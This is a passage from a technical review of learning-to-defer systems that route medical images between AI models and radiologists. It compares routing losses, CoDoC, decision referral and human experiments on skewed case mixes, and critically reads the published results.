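Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, treat the locked predictor as another expert, so the router picks the best option from a fixed list. They prove that their two-stage losses have both kinds of consistency when the list has two entries. For longer lists, the proof requires further assumptions.

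Losses with better theoretical guarantees have not always produced better routers. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) trained two-stage routers on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read. When their system deferred a case, it could also show the radiologist the AI's output. The best network trained with a formal deferral surrogate loss was right on 94.4% of the labels, while one trained with ordinary cross-entropy to predict who would be right reached 97.5%. With so few images, how easy a loss is to optimise may matter more than how well it would behave with unlimited data. The comparison covers only one formal loss, so it is weak evidence against the others.

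### Choosing among several experts

Many departments have several radiologists with different strengths. The optimal rule is then to find the expert most likely to be right about the case and defer to her if she is more likely to be right than the predictor. Adding experts can't make this rule less accurate, since the router can always ignore them.

The usual training method adds a "defer" output for each expert and a loss term for each one who was right. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can make a system trained this way worse. This happens because the shares for the diagnoses shrink. In the example with 100 mammograms and one radiologist, the best shares for "cancer" and "normal" were 38% and 16%. With ten such radiologists, the total they are divided by grows from 1.85 to 9.5, and the shares fall to 7% and 3%. "Cancer" is still ahead,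 but by four percentage points instead of 22, so a network trained on limited data can easily confuse the two. The predictor then underfits, meaning that it fails to learn patterns that are present in the data.

Liu and colleagues propose a loss called PiCCE, which includes a term for only one expert per case. That expert is the one the network already scores highest among those who were right. They tested PiCCE with simulated experts on dog breeds from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and with real annotators on two image datasets, MiceBone and Chaoyang. The table shows the share of cases that the whole system got wrong.

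| Dataset | Experts | Usual loss | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (simulated experts) | 4 | 42.74% | 42.10% |
| ImageNet (simulated experts) | 20 | 48.00% | 41.32% |
| MiceBone (real annotators) | 2 | 15.17% | 15.23% |
| MiceBone (real annotators) | 8 | 16.72% | 13.35% |
| Chaoyang (real annotators) | 2 | 1.32% | 1.22% |
| Chaoyang (real annotators) | 8 | 3.35% | 2.04% |

The one-vs-all loss did far worse on ImageNet, where its error rose from 45.77% with four experts to 66.56% with 20. PiCCE prevented most of this kind of increase, though its error on Chaoyang still rose in the version shown here. The usual loss also deferred more as the number of experts grew. On MiceBone, its coverage fell from 61% with two annotators to 44% with eight, so people had more cases to handle. The system also made more errors.

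Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that PiCCE has its own flaw. Suppose a general radiologist and a children's specialist both read a child's X-ray correctly, but the network scores the generalist slightly higher. Only the generalist's score gets a term in the loss, and because the shares must add up to 1, training pushes the specialist's score down even though she was right. The generalist is then more likely to be chosen for the next such case, and the specialist may hardly ever get the cases she is best at. Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is consistent under a condition on the best expert, but their result describes the minimum of the loss, and one expert's early lead can affect whether training reaches that minimum.

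Montreuil and colleagues instead separate the two tasks. The possible answers share one set of probabilities that add up to 1, and each expert has an independent probability of being right. Adding an expert no longer weakens the diagnosis, and training always credits a specialist who is right. At its minimum, the loss also gives the exact probabilities for both, which addresses the calibration problem. It beat the usual loss in all 36 matched comparisons on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. All the real datasets were general benchmarks rather than medical ones, so its value for a radiology department is unknown.

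### Setting a limit on deferrals

Training with a surrogate loss leads to the share of deferred cases that minimises errors, which may require more expert readings than a clinic can afford. The exact method of Mozannar, Lang and colleagues can cap this share during training and can also require equal error rates for different groups of patients. With the other methods, developers usually train first and then set how far the "defer" score must exceed the highest answer score for a case to go to an expert.

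This is convenient but can work badly with a jointly trained predictor. If the predictor was trained on the assumption that the clinician would take 40% of cases, but the clinic can only manage 10%, the predictor has to decide many cases that its training gave little weight to.

The limit on deferrals also doesn't determine which patients are deferred. Pesenti and colleagues trained three kinds of router on chest X-rays to find pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), which appeared in 3.21% of the training images. When the routers deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with pneumothorax. This could help a screening programme, since more of the dangerous cases reach a person. But it also gives the clinician a skewed sample of cases, while the usual training methods assume that her accuracy doesn't depend on what else the router sends her.

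### Two answers for every case

All these methods need training cases with both the true answer and the clinician's own answer, and the two must come from different sources. Hospitals have many images with a diagnosis and many with a radiologist's report. If the report also serves as the true answer, the radiologist always appears to be right and the router learns to defer every case. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues suggest taking the true answer from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert's answer from another radiologist who was not part of it, which requires at least four readings per image.

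Datasets often fall short of this standard. In a popular collection of tweets for detecting hate speech, three people labelled each tweet, and the majority label counts as correct. Researchers then use one of the three labels, chosen at random, as the expert's answer. Because that label also counted towards the majority, the expert will seem more accurate than an outsider would.

Sun and colleagues used Collab-CXR, which they describe as the only public dataset suitable for their purpose. It has readings by up to ten radiologists, but not the same ones for every image. A separate router for each radiologist would have had too little data, so the researchers pooled the readings into one average expert. The router could then learn which findings radiologists in general read well, but nothing about the particular radiologist who would receive the case.

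The common solution is to simulate the expert. A typical simulated expert is perfect on some categories and guesses on the others, as in one of the tests by Mozannar, Lang and colleagues. Simulation provides unlimited answers, and the researcher knows the expert's true accuracy, so it is a good way to check whether a loss does what the theory predicts. Good results with a simulated expert are much weaker evidence that the system would help a clinic. A real radiologist's errors depend on details of the image, and often on the same faint or hidden features that mislead the AI. A simulation that leaves this out probably makes the expert too easy to predict and her errors too different from the model's.

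Developers can reduce the number of expert answers they need in several ways. They can train in two stages, so that the predictor learns from every case with a known diagnosis and only the router needs the clinician's readings. They can also use a simple router, which needs less data and can be built on image features that a large network has already learned. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) uses active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the cases where the expert's label should be most informative.

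A newly hired radiologist has no past answers on which to train a router. Mou and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Tailor and colleagues that uses meta-learning to adapt to experts who were not in the training data. The method learns from many people how experts tend to differ, so that a router can adjust to a new expert from a few answers.

### Experts whose accuracy drifts

A clinician may be less accurate when she is tired, so even a good record of her work can mislead if it averages over the whole day. Mou and colleagues proposed a router designed to track these changes. It uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network receives the current image and whether the expert was right on the most recent case for which this was known. It can pick up both regular patterns, such as a decline before lunch, and unexpected changes on a particular day.

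Their main test used CIFAR-10 and the records of 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 images. For 18 of the workers, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. The researchers chose three of these 18 and simulated an expert for each, whose chance of being right followed that worker's accuracy curve. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system over sequences of 50 images.

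| Worker | Ordinary router | Router that follows drift | Same router without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

Nearly all of the gain remained when the router got no feedback about the expert's answers. The router had learned from the training data when each worker's accuracy would fall, and accuracy followed the same curve in the test. Feedback became more useful when the expert's accuracy departed from that curve. Feedback added 0.58 points during a temporary 15-point drop in worker 454's accuracy.

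The simulated experts' accuracy depended only on the time, so the researchers also replayed the workers' real answers. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but with 200 answers per worker, the smallest could be due to chance. The results are encouraging for people whose accuracy changes a lot, but most of the workers were much steadier, and tracking their accuracy over time would improve routing little.

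The medical test is further from real practice. Mou and colleagues took the shape of the drift from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which became less like the final approved versions as the day went on. They scaled this pattern to the range of accuracy among radiologists who had read images from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The resulting drift was too small to change the routing decisions over the week, so they amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. With this expert, the new router raised the average AUROC, a measure of how well the system separates images with and without a finding, from 0.792 to 0.836. Mou and colleagues rightly call this a stress test. The unamplified result suggests that ordinary fatigue may often make no difference to who should read an X-ray.

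A router that follows drift in an expert's accuracy also limits its own evidence, because it can observe that accuracy only on the cases it defers, and only once someone has established the truth. If a radiologist has a bad hour and the router stops sending her cases, it can't tell whether she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to find out. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the available experts and their reliability can change and the system learns only from the choices it made.

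In the CIFAR-10 tests, feedback that arrived every ten images was almost as good as immediate feedback. Feedback in breast screening is much slower. A biopsy result can take days, and a missed cancer may not be found for years, so a screening router could hardly use feedback to detect fatigue during a shift. It would have to rely on how fatigue usually develops over the working day.

Mou and colleagues also point out a risk for oversight. When the router estimates that the clinician has become less reliable, the AI takes over more cases, and fewer people are checking for its mistakes. They recommend that experts keep the power to override the AI.

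## Tests on past cases with recorded clinician readings

Researchers can test a deferral system on hospital archives without putting any patient at risk. The archives hold old images, doctors' decisions about them and the diagnoses that followed. Researchers run the AI and the router on the images to see which cases the system would have kept. They use the AI's answer for those cases and the doctor's recorded answer for the deferred ones, then compare all the answers with the later diagnoses.

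Tests on past cases use errors that doctors actually made, while some other tests simulate the expert. In their test on chest X-rays, for example, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a radiologist whose chance of being right depended only on whether the image showed a support device, such as a pacemaker.

### How CoDoC decides what to defer

CoDoC, the Google router that works only from another AI's score, had one of the broadest tests on past cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in the preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. A revised version appeared in Nature Medicine in July 2023 with the same headline results. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

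The AI that reads the images cannot be changed, so CoDoC uses only its scores. A fixed cut-off turns each score into "cancer" or "normal". The past cases that train the router fall into four groups: cancers the clinician found, cancers she missed, healthy women she cleared and healthy women she recalled. CoDoC estimates how the AI's scores are spread within each group.

From these four curves it calculates an advantage function, A(z), which measures how much the system gains by deferring cases with score z. Below the cut-off, the AI would call every case normal. Deferring then gains the cancers that the clinician finds, at the cost of the healthy women she recalls:

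A(z) = λ · P(z, found | cancer) − (1 − λ) · P(z, recalled | healthy)

Above the cut-off, the AI would recall everyone. Deferring gains the healthy women whom the clinician clears and costs the cancers she misses:

A(z) = (1 − λ) · P(z, cleared | healthy) − λ · P(z, missed | cancer)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC defers wherever A(z) is positive, so the edges of the deferral zone are where the curve crosses zero.

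Suppose that λ is ½ and that a band of scores just below the cut-off contains 4% of all cancers and 2% of all healthy women. The clinician found three-quarters of these cancers and recalled a tenth of these healthy women. Deferring the band raises sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.2, so CoDoC defers it. Another band, at the bottom of the scale, contains 1% of all cancers and 60% of all healthy women. The clinician found half of these cancers and recalled 2% of these healthy women. Deferring this band would raise sensitivity by 0.5 points and lower specificity by 1.2, so CoDoC leaves it to the AI.

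Setting λ to ½ would count one missed cancer as heavily as about 61 false alarms. The British test set had about 61 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so one percentage point of specificity was about 254 women, while one point of sensitivity was about four.

A simpler method, which Dvijotham and colleagues call threshold search, tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that does best on the training cases. With few cancers in the data, many pairs do equally well. CoDoC avoids these ties by replacing each case with a small hump centred on its score and adding the humps together into smooth curves that cross zero at definite points. Too little smoothing would let a few odd cases move the deferral zone, and too much would hide real differences, so the developers choose the amount using separate validation cases. The two methods gave nearly identical results on the large British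 and Bangladeshi datasets, but CoDoC did better on a smaller dataset from New York.

### CoDoC in breast screening

The British replay used the records of 25,856 women who attended two screening centres in England between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In the main comparison, CoDoC deferred to the usual double reading, including arbitration. This arrangement produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, with the same number of missed cancers and 66% less reading work.

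Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that CoDoC achieved the reduction "without missing any true positives", which could give the impression that it missed no cancers. In fact, both CoDoC and double reading missed about a third of the 414. The preprint gives these results:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
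| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |

When set for specificity, CoDoC with double reading would have found about three more cancers than double reading alone and caused about 200 fewer false alarms. That is a reduction of about a fifth, so the 25% figure may come from a slightly different setting. The number of readings per woman would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7. Even with the smaller reduction in false alarms, this is a very good result for a router that uses only one number about each case.

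The setting for sensitivity would have found about 14 more cancers than double reading but caused about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its specificity as non-inferior, but their test allowed a margin of five percentage points. Double reading recalled 3.9% of the healthy women, so a system that recalled twice as many could still have passed.

The same margin affects the paper's boldest claim, that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 0.15 readings per woman. At that setting, it would have found about 13 fewer cancers than double reading and caused about 100 fewer false alarms. This is hard to call more accurate, though some programmes might accept the trade-off for the time it saves.

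Other results suggest that the router had learned general patterns. It improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader in the test set, although none of them had contributed to its training. It also deferred to the reader more often for women over 70, for whom the AI gave too many false alarms, even though its inputs did not include age. This recovered much of the specificity lost in that group, but the reader alone still had higher specificity.

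In New York, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, CoDoC worked with an AI from other developers. It raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% with 53% fewer readings, while sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. The percentages imply that the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so this is weak evidence that sensitivity was unchanged. A third test used a community screening centre in the United States whose patients were not in the AI's training data. Sensitivity rose by 6.9 percentage points at one setting (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2).

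### When deferring does not help

The test on past tuberculosis cases is useful because CoDoC partly failed. At three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Three radiologists and five commercial AI systems read the X-rays, and the researchers checked their readings against the laboratory results. In practice, a clinic would use the X-ray to decide who needs the laboratory test, so each false positive would lead to an unnecessary test. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

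| AI system | Sensitivity, AI alone | Sensitivity, CoDoC | Specificity, AI alone | Specificity, CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

For the first three systems, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15% at about the same sensitivity, while sending roughly one X-ray in three or four to a radiologist. For the two strongest systems, specificity also rose, but sensitivity fell by a percentage point or more. A stricter cut-off would have had a similar effect without involving a radiologist.

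Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better router could have helped these two systems. They allowed the router up to ten separate deferral zones and trained it on the test cases, which should inflate its results. Even then, it hardly improved on the AI alone. Any rule that uses only the AI's score would therefore have helped little on these X-rays. A router that could examine the image might still find cases that the radiologists read better than the AI.

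Dvijotham and colleagues suggest that where radiologists have to review an AI's work for quality assurance, the same analysis can also show when they are least likely to find its errors. A hospital could run this analysis before installing a router, since it needs only past scores, readings and diagnoses.

Later work has extended the method to diseases with several stages. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used an advantage function in a system that grades liver scarring on a five-stage scale. The AI graded between 74% and 92% of cases in three groups of patients, and the grades for the rest came from radiologists' actual reports. On an index where 1 is perfect grading, the combined system scored 0.92 in the first group, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists and 0.90 for the AI alone. It matched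 the radiologists at the second hospital with a score of 0.87, and scored 0.86 against their 0.84 at the third. As in Dhaka, routing improved accuracy little, if at all, although it saved most of the readings.

### Decision referral and its safety net

Vara's early research used threshold search. Leibig and colleagues gathered nearly 1.2 million examinations from eight German screening sites, developed their system on data from six sites and kept the other two for an external test. They call the method decision referral. For the main setting, they chose the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers in the validation data scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of the normal examinations scored below it. The table gives results from the two external sites for this setting and two others.

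| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly closed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, set to close more cases | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, set to find more cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the combination at the main setting was better than the radiologist on both. This works because the AI decides only the cases where its score is extreme, and it is more accurate on those, with an AUROC of 0.982 compared with 0.951 overall.

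The 2.6-point gain in sensitivity is net. If 3% of the cancers at the external sites also fell below the lower threshold, the AI closed about 84 of the 2,793 as normal, all of which double reading had found. Sensitivity still rose because the upper threshold, which Leibig and colleagues call a safety net, caught a larger number of cancers that the individual radiologist had missed. A hospital that looked only at the net gain would not see the cancers the AI had closed.

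The replay counted a score above the upper threshold as a recall. In a clinic, Leibig and colleagues intended such a score to trigger a warning only if the radiologist had already read the images and judged them normal or benign. Examinations below the lower threshold would reach her with a normal report already filled in. The replay was run as if she accepted every such report and every warning. Leibig and colleagues point out that correcting the AI's errors could only improve the results, but she might also dismiss a correct warning, and then the safety net would catch fewer cancers than the table shows. PRAIM, a large prospective study in Germany, later followed radiologists who worked with a system of this kind.

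The study also compared the AI with a single radiologist, whereas German programmes use two. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both radiologists could use decision referral, which would save more work than replacing one of them with the AI. But if they both used the same AI, they would skip the same examinations, and the second reader could no longer catch a cancer that the AI had missed. Leibig and colleagues say this arrangement needs further research that includes interval cancers, which their data left out.

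A 2025 Dutch study used past mammograms to compare a hybrid system with double reading. The AI estimated the probability of cancer and, separately, its own uncertainty. When its uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram. The data covered 41,469 examinations from Utrecht, with 332 screen-detected cancers and 34 interval cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading*. The AI decided 38% of the examinations. RSNA News' *AI improves mammogram interpretation* reports that the hybrid system had a recall rate of 23.6 per 1,000 and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under double reading. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 when its uncertainty was low and 0.87 when it was high, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast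 cancer screening*.

These gains are more modest than CoDoC's, since the system saved work but barely changed accuracy. Verboom, who led the study, expected that AI would eventually read some women's mammograms without a radiologist, but told RSNA News, "We're not there yet". About a year later, Vara received its CE mark for a product that does this.

### Deferring when the AI is unsure

A confidence threshold can work well without an estimate of the clinician's skill. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) tested one with an AI that looked for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure that kills about 40% of patients. The test used 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients at the University of Michigan. At least six of nine physicians read each X-ray and rated how sure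 they were. The researchers scored each physician against the majority view of the others.

| Strategy | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | X-rays a physician reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 76.7–85.0% | all |
| Physician first, AI if the physician is unsure | 82.4% | 78.1–86.2% | all |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 80.6–88.7% | none |
| AI first, physician if the AI is unsure | 86.9% | 83.5–90.3% | 21% |
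| Weighted average of both | 87.1% | 83.6–90.5% | all |

The order matters because the AI was better at flagging the cases it was unsure about. It flagged 20.8% of the X-rays, and on those the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the AI 59.6%. Sending them to physicians therefore raised accuracy by about ten points on a fifth of the cases, which accounts for the roughly two points by which the AI-first strategy beat the AI alone. Physicians said they were unsure about only 5.6% of the X-rays. The AI was much more accurate on those (79.4% against 62.6%), but there were too few of them to raise overall accuracy by much. A few physicians were often confident and wrong, and a system that uses the AI only when physicians say they are unsure cannot correct those errors.

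The intervals overlap a good deal, and with only 115 patients, the AI-first strategy's advantage over the AI alone could be due to chance. The evidence that it outperforms physicians is a little stronger. It was more accurate than eight of the nine, although the difference was statistically significant for only three.

A hospital would also probably save fewer than 79% of the readings. Farzaneh and colleagues note that physicians look at these X-rays for other reasons too, such as checking that a breathing tube is in the right place. Dvijotham and colleagues make a similar point about Dhaka, where a radiologist might notice a disease other than tuberculosis. A replay that scores a single diagnosis doesn't count anything else the clinician finds, and those findings would be missed if the system handled the case without her.

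In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) gave a learned router information about the AI's uncertainty. They trained 50 copies of a diagnostic network from different random starting points. A second network received all 50 predictions and two measures of their uncertainty, then either made a diagnosis or deferred. They trained this network with a version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss and compared it with an ordinary deferral network that received neither the predictions nor the uncertainty measures.

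For fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), the new router deferred 36% of patients and the ordinary one 69%, and both reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of true cases that a system finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. For heart attacks, the rates were 38% and 55% at an F1 of 0.88. In a task that used simple tables of hospital data, the difference was small, at 49% against 54%.

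These results are weaker evidence about deferral than they seem, because the researchers had no clinician readings to use. The F1 scores cover only the cases the AI kept. The study also gives scores for all patients, but these assume that the human expert diagnoses every deferred patient correctly. The researchers treated the penalty for deferring as constant. They did show that a router can pick out the AI's reliable cases more efficiently when its inputs include how far several versions of the AI agree.

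Routers with equal F1 scores can also differ dangerously in sensitivity. For pneumothorax, both routers had an F1 of 0.84, but the ordinary one had a sensitivity of 42% and the new one 85%. With a sensitivity of 42%, the F1 for detecting the disease cannot exceed 0.59, so the published scores seem to measure how well the ordinary router recognised patients without the disease. This interpretation makes the new router look even better, but a hospital should choose between routers on their sensitivity and specificity rather than their F1 scores.

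### Deferring with the AI's advice

In all these systems, the clinician's recorded answer was made without the AI's help. A router could also choose whether to show the clinician the AI's output. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) proposed this for written reports. Their language model sent clinicians its most uncertain cases, along with a probability and the best reason for and against the diagnosis.

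Sun and colleagues applied the idea to chest X-rays in September 2026. They could test it on past cases because the Collab-CXR dataset records how radiologists read the images both with and without AI assistance. For each possible finding, the router had three options: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI's output. Using the same option for every decision gave accuracies of 92.0%, 91.9% and 92.3%, respectively. Ordinary deferral, which could choose only between the first two, reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. With all three options, the router reached 97.5% and deferred 38.2% of the decisions.

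A gain of more than five points from one extra option would be remarkable, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The dataset has only 324 images, and the radiologist in the replay is an average of multiple readers, which partly removes their individual errors.

The most puzzling result is that the router still reached 97.5% when it received only the name of the finding, such as "fracture", and nothing about the patient's image or the AI's answer. Such a router can make only one choice for each of the 14 findings and must apply it to every patient. It can learn, for example, that the AI should decide about all fractures and an assisted radiologist about all enlarged hearts, but it cannot pick out the difficult fractures. To reach that accuracy this way, the three options must have very different strengths across findings, even though their averages are almost equal.

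That is possible, but it fits poorly with the result for ordinary deferral. Sun and colleagues report that the AI did much better than the unassisted radiologist on some findings. The two have almost the same average, so the radiologist must have done better on others. A list that chose the better of the two for each finding should therefore have beaten 92.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the ordinary router overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. Overfitting is not a very satisfying explanation when the router had only 14 choices to learn. The result needs repeating on new images before a hospital relies on it.

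The 38.2% is also a share of decisions about individual findings, and each X-ray involves up to 14 of these decisions. A radiologist has to open the image if the router defers any of them. A router that uses only the finding's name defers the same findings on every X-ray, so if it defers even one, a radiologist has to look at every image. The share of X-rays the AI handles alone would be zero, however many individual decisions it made.

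Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, and accuracy rose to 98.8% and 96.9%. Neither dataset contains readings by radiologists who had AI assistance, so the researchers simulated both those readings and the AI's own answers by changing correct answers to wrong ones at a rate that depended on the finding. They set these rates to resemble the error pattern in Collab-CXR. The results therefore show that the router can use such a pattern where one exists, but add little evidence that the errors of real radiologists and AI systems follow it.

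The paper describes itself as the first evaluation of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, but CoDoC was evaluated this way in 2022. That evaluation used a trained router, a locked AI and the recorded decisions of British and American radiologists. Zheng and colleagues did another such evaluation in 2025. The claim could hold only under a narrower definition of learning to defer, perhaps one that excludes routers that use only the AI's score. Strong and Noble, who also co-wrote the new paper, had cited CoDoC as a deferral system in their own work the year before. The replay of a router that chooses whether the radiologist gets the AI's advice does seem to be new.

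### Readings from before the router existed

Every replay with recorded readings assumes that clinicians would read the deferred cases as they did when those cases were mixed with all the others, and there is good reason to doubt this. Suppose that 6 in 1,000 women have a cancer that is visible on the mammogram, and that the AI correctly closes 630 of the 1,000 examinations as normal. The radiologist then reads 370 examinations with 6 cancers among them, or about 16 per 1,000, and she knows that the AI did not consider these women clearly normal. She may look harder and find more cancers, recall more healthy women, or tire sooner because few of her cases are easy. A replay cannot show which of these would happen, and researchers have begun to test this in experiments with people.

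Physicians might also have rated their certainty differently if they had known that the AI would take over the cases they were unsure about, as Farzaneh and colleagues acknowledge. Dvijotham and colleagues say that measuring the real gains would require prospective studies.

Whether a replay counts a case as cancer also depends partly on the original decisions. Doctors usually find a cancer because the woman was recalled or later developed symptoms. If the AI would have recalled a woman whom both radiologists cleared, but her cancer appeared only after the follow-up ended, the replay counts that correct recall as a false alarm. A long follow-up, such as the 39 months in the British data, reduces this problem. The replay by Leibig and colleagues included only screen-detected cancers, so it could not credit the AI for finding a tumour that both readers had missed.

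Replaying past cases helps with oversight because the archive contains a human reading of every case, including those the router would have kept for the AI. Researchers can therefore count the cancers that radiologists found in cases the AI would have cleared. Once a hospital starts using the router, nobody reads the kept cases, so this comparison is no longer possible. However, a replay cannot show whether radiologists who see only deferred cases would notice if the AI started to fail, because the radiologists in the archive read every case.

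## Experiments on people who are given only some of the cases

Experiments give several reasons to think that clinicians may judge deferred cases differently than they would if they saw every case. But few of these experiments involved clinicians, and the effects were not all in the same direction.

### How a router changes the mix of cases

The three chest X-ray routers of Pesenti and colleagues deferred a tenth of all cases but 38 to 48% of those with pneumothorax. A plain confidence threshold raised the share of pneumothorax among deferred cases the most. If pneumothorax was as common in the test images as in training, it made up about 12 to 16% of the deferred cases. It would then be four or five times as common as before among the cases a radiologist reads, but most of those cases would still be negative.

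Pesenti and colleagues produced much more unbalanced sets of deferred cases by removing examples of one class from the training data. With galaxy photographs, that class's share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90% for two routers and to 67% for the third. With tweets, it rose from about half to about 90% for all three. Only the training data changed, so these results show what can happen when a model often receives a kind of case that it rarely saw in training. A disease that is rare both in the training data and in the clinic would probably remain a minority of the deferred cases, as pneumothorax did.

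### Galaxies in a skewed pile

To find out whether the mix of cases affects people's judgment, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the 226 who left the browser tab at most once. Each participant sorted 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth" after seeing 12 examples and doing four practice trials. The researchers told participants that an AI model had deferred the images to a person, but told them nothing about the mix or whether their answers were right.

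The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group of 73 people saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, 72 people saw 90% smooth galaxies, and 81 saw 90% non-smooth ones. All the images came from the same two pools of 135, so differences between the images are unlikely to explain the results. The two figures marked "about" are inferred from the published averages.

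| Pile | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on the whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever kind was common in their pile, which lowered their accuracy on the whole pile by about ten percentage points. They did better on the rare kind, although the rise from 72% to 79% for smooth galaxies could be due to chance. With both kinds weighted equally, accuracy averaged 75% in the balanced pile and 74% and 72% in the skewed ones. The participants therefore lost little of their ability to tell the galaxies apart.

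They became less willing to give the common answer. The averages imply that people who were given 90% smooth images answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. If they had judged each image as the balanced group did, they would have given that answer about 67% of the time.

### The test-taker's effect

Pesenti and colleagues think this may be an example of the test-taker's effect. A student who has answered "C" to four questions in a row may doubt the next "C", because she expects the right answers to be spread evenly, and may change an answer that was correct. Someone sorting galaxies might similarly expect about half to be smooth and become suspicious when nearly all of them look smooth.

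The main result fits this explanation, but the researchers had predicted only that a skewed pile would affect people's decisions, not that accuracy would fall on the common class. They looked for the test-taker's effect afterwards, in an exploratory analysis of trials where a participant's answer differed from the previous one. In the two skewed piles, but not in the balanced one, these switches were less likely to be correct after a longer run of identical answers.

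The decline is weaker support than it seems, because it would appear even if people paid no attention to runs. If a participant with the average accuracies for the 90% smooth pile judged every galaxy independently, their switches would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and about 43% of the time after five identical ones. This is because long runs of "smooth" are more common than long runs of "non-smooth", so a long run usually ends with a switch to "non-smooth", an answer that is usually wrong in that pile.

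Alternatively, people may have compared each galaxy with those they had just seen, so that a faint irregularity stood out after many smooth ones. Telling some participants the true mix of galaxies could help separate the explanations, because it should correct a false expectation but might not remove a visual contrast. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which would be an easy precaution in a clinic too.

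Applying the ten-point loss to radiologists would be a mistake, because the participants were beginners who worked for about ten minutes, and the "right" answer was the majority view of earlier volunteers. The participants' accuracy did not change noticeably over the three blocks of 50 images, so they apparently did not adapt to the mix, but they had no feedback to learn it from. A radiologist knows from experience that most screening mammograms are normal, so she is unlikely to expect half of them to show cancer. But she might misjudge how common cancer is among the cases a new router sends her.

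### Rare cancers and the prevalence effect

Research on visual search predicts the opposite kind of error. People miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They tend to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting one. Pesenti and colleagues note that the effect typically appears when targets make up no more than 10% of cases. In almost all screening programmes, the share is well below that.

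Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in breast screening. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the regular work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each test case went to only one radiologist. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them each read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

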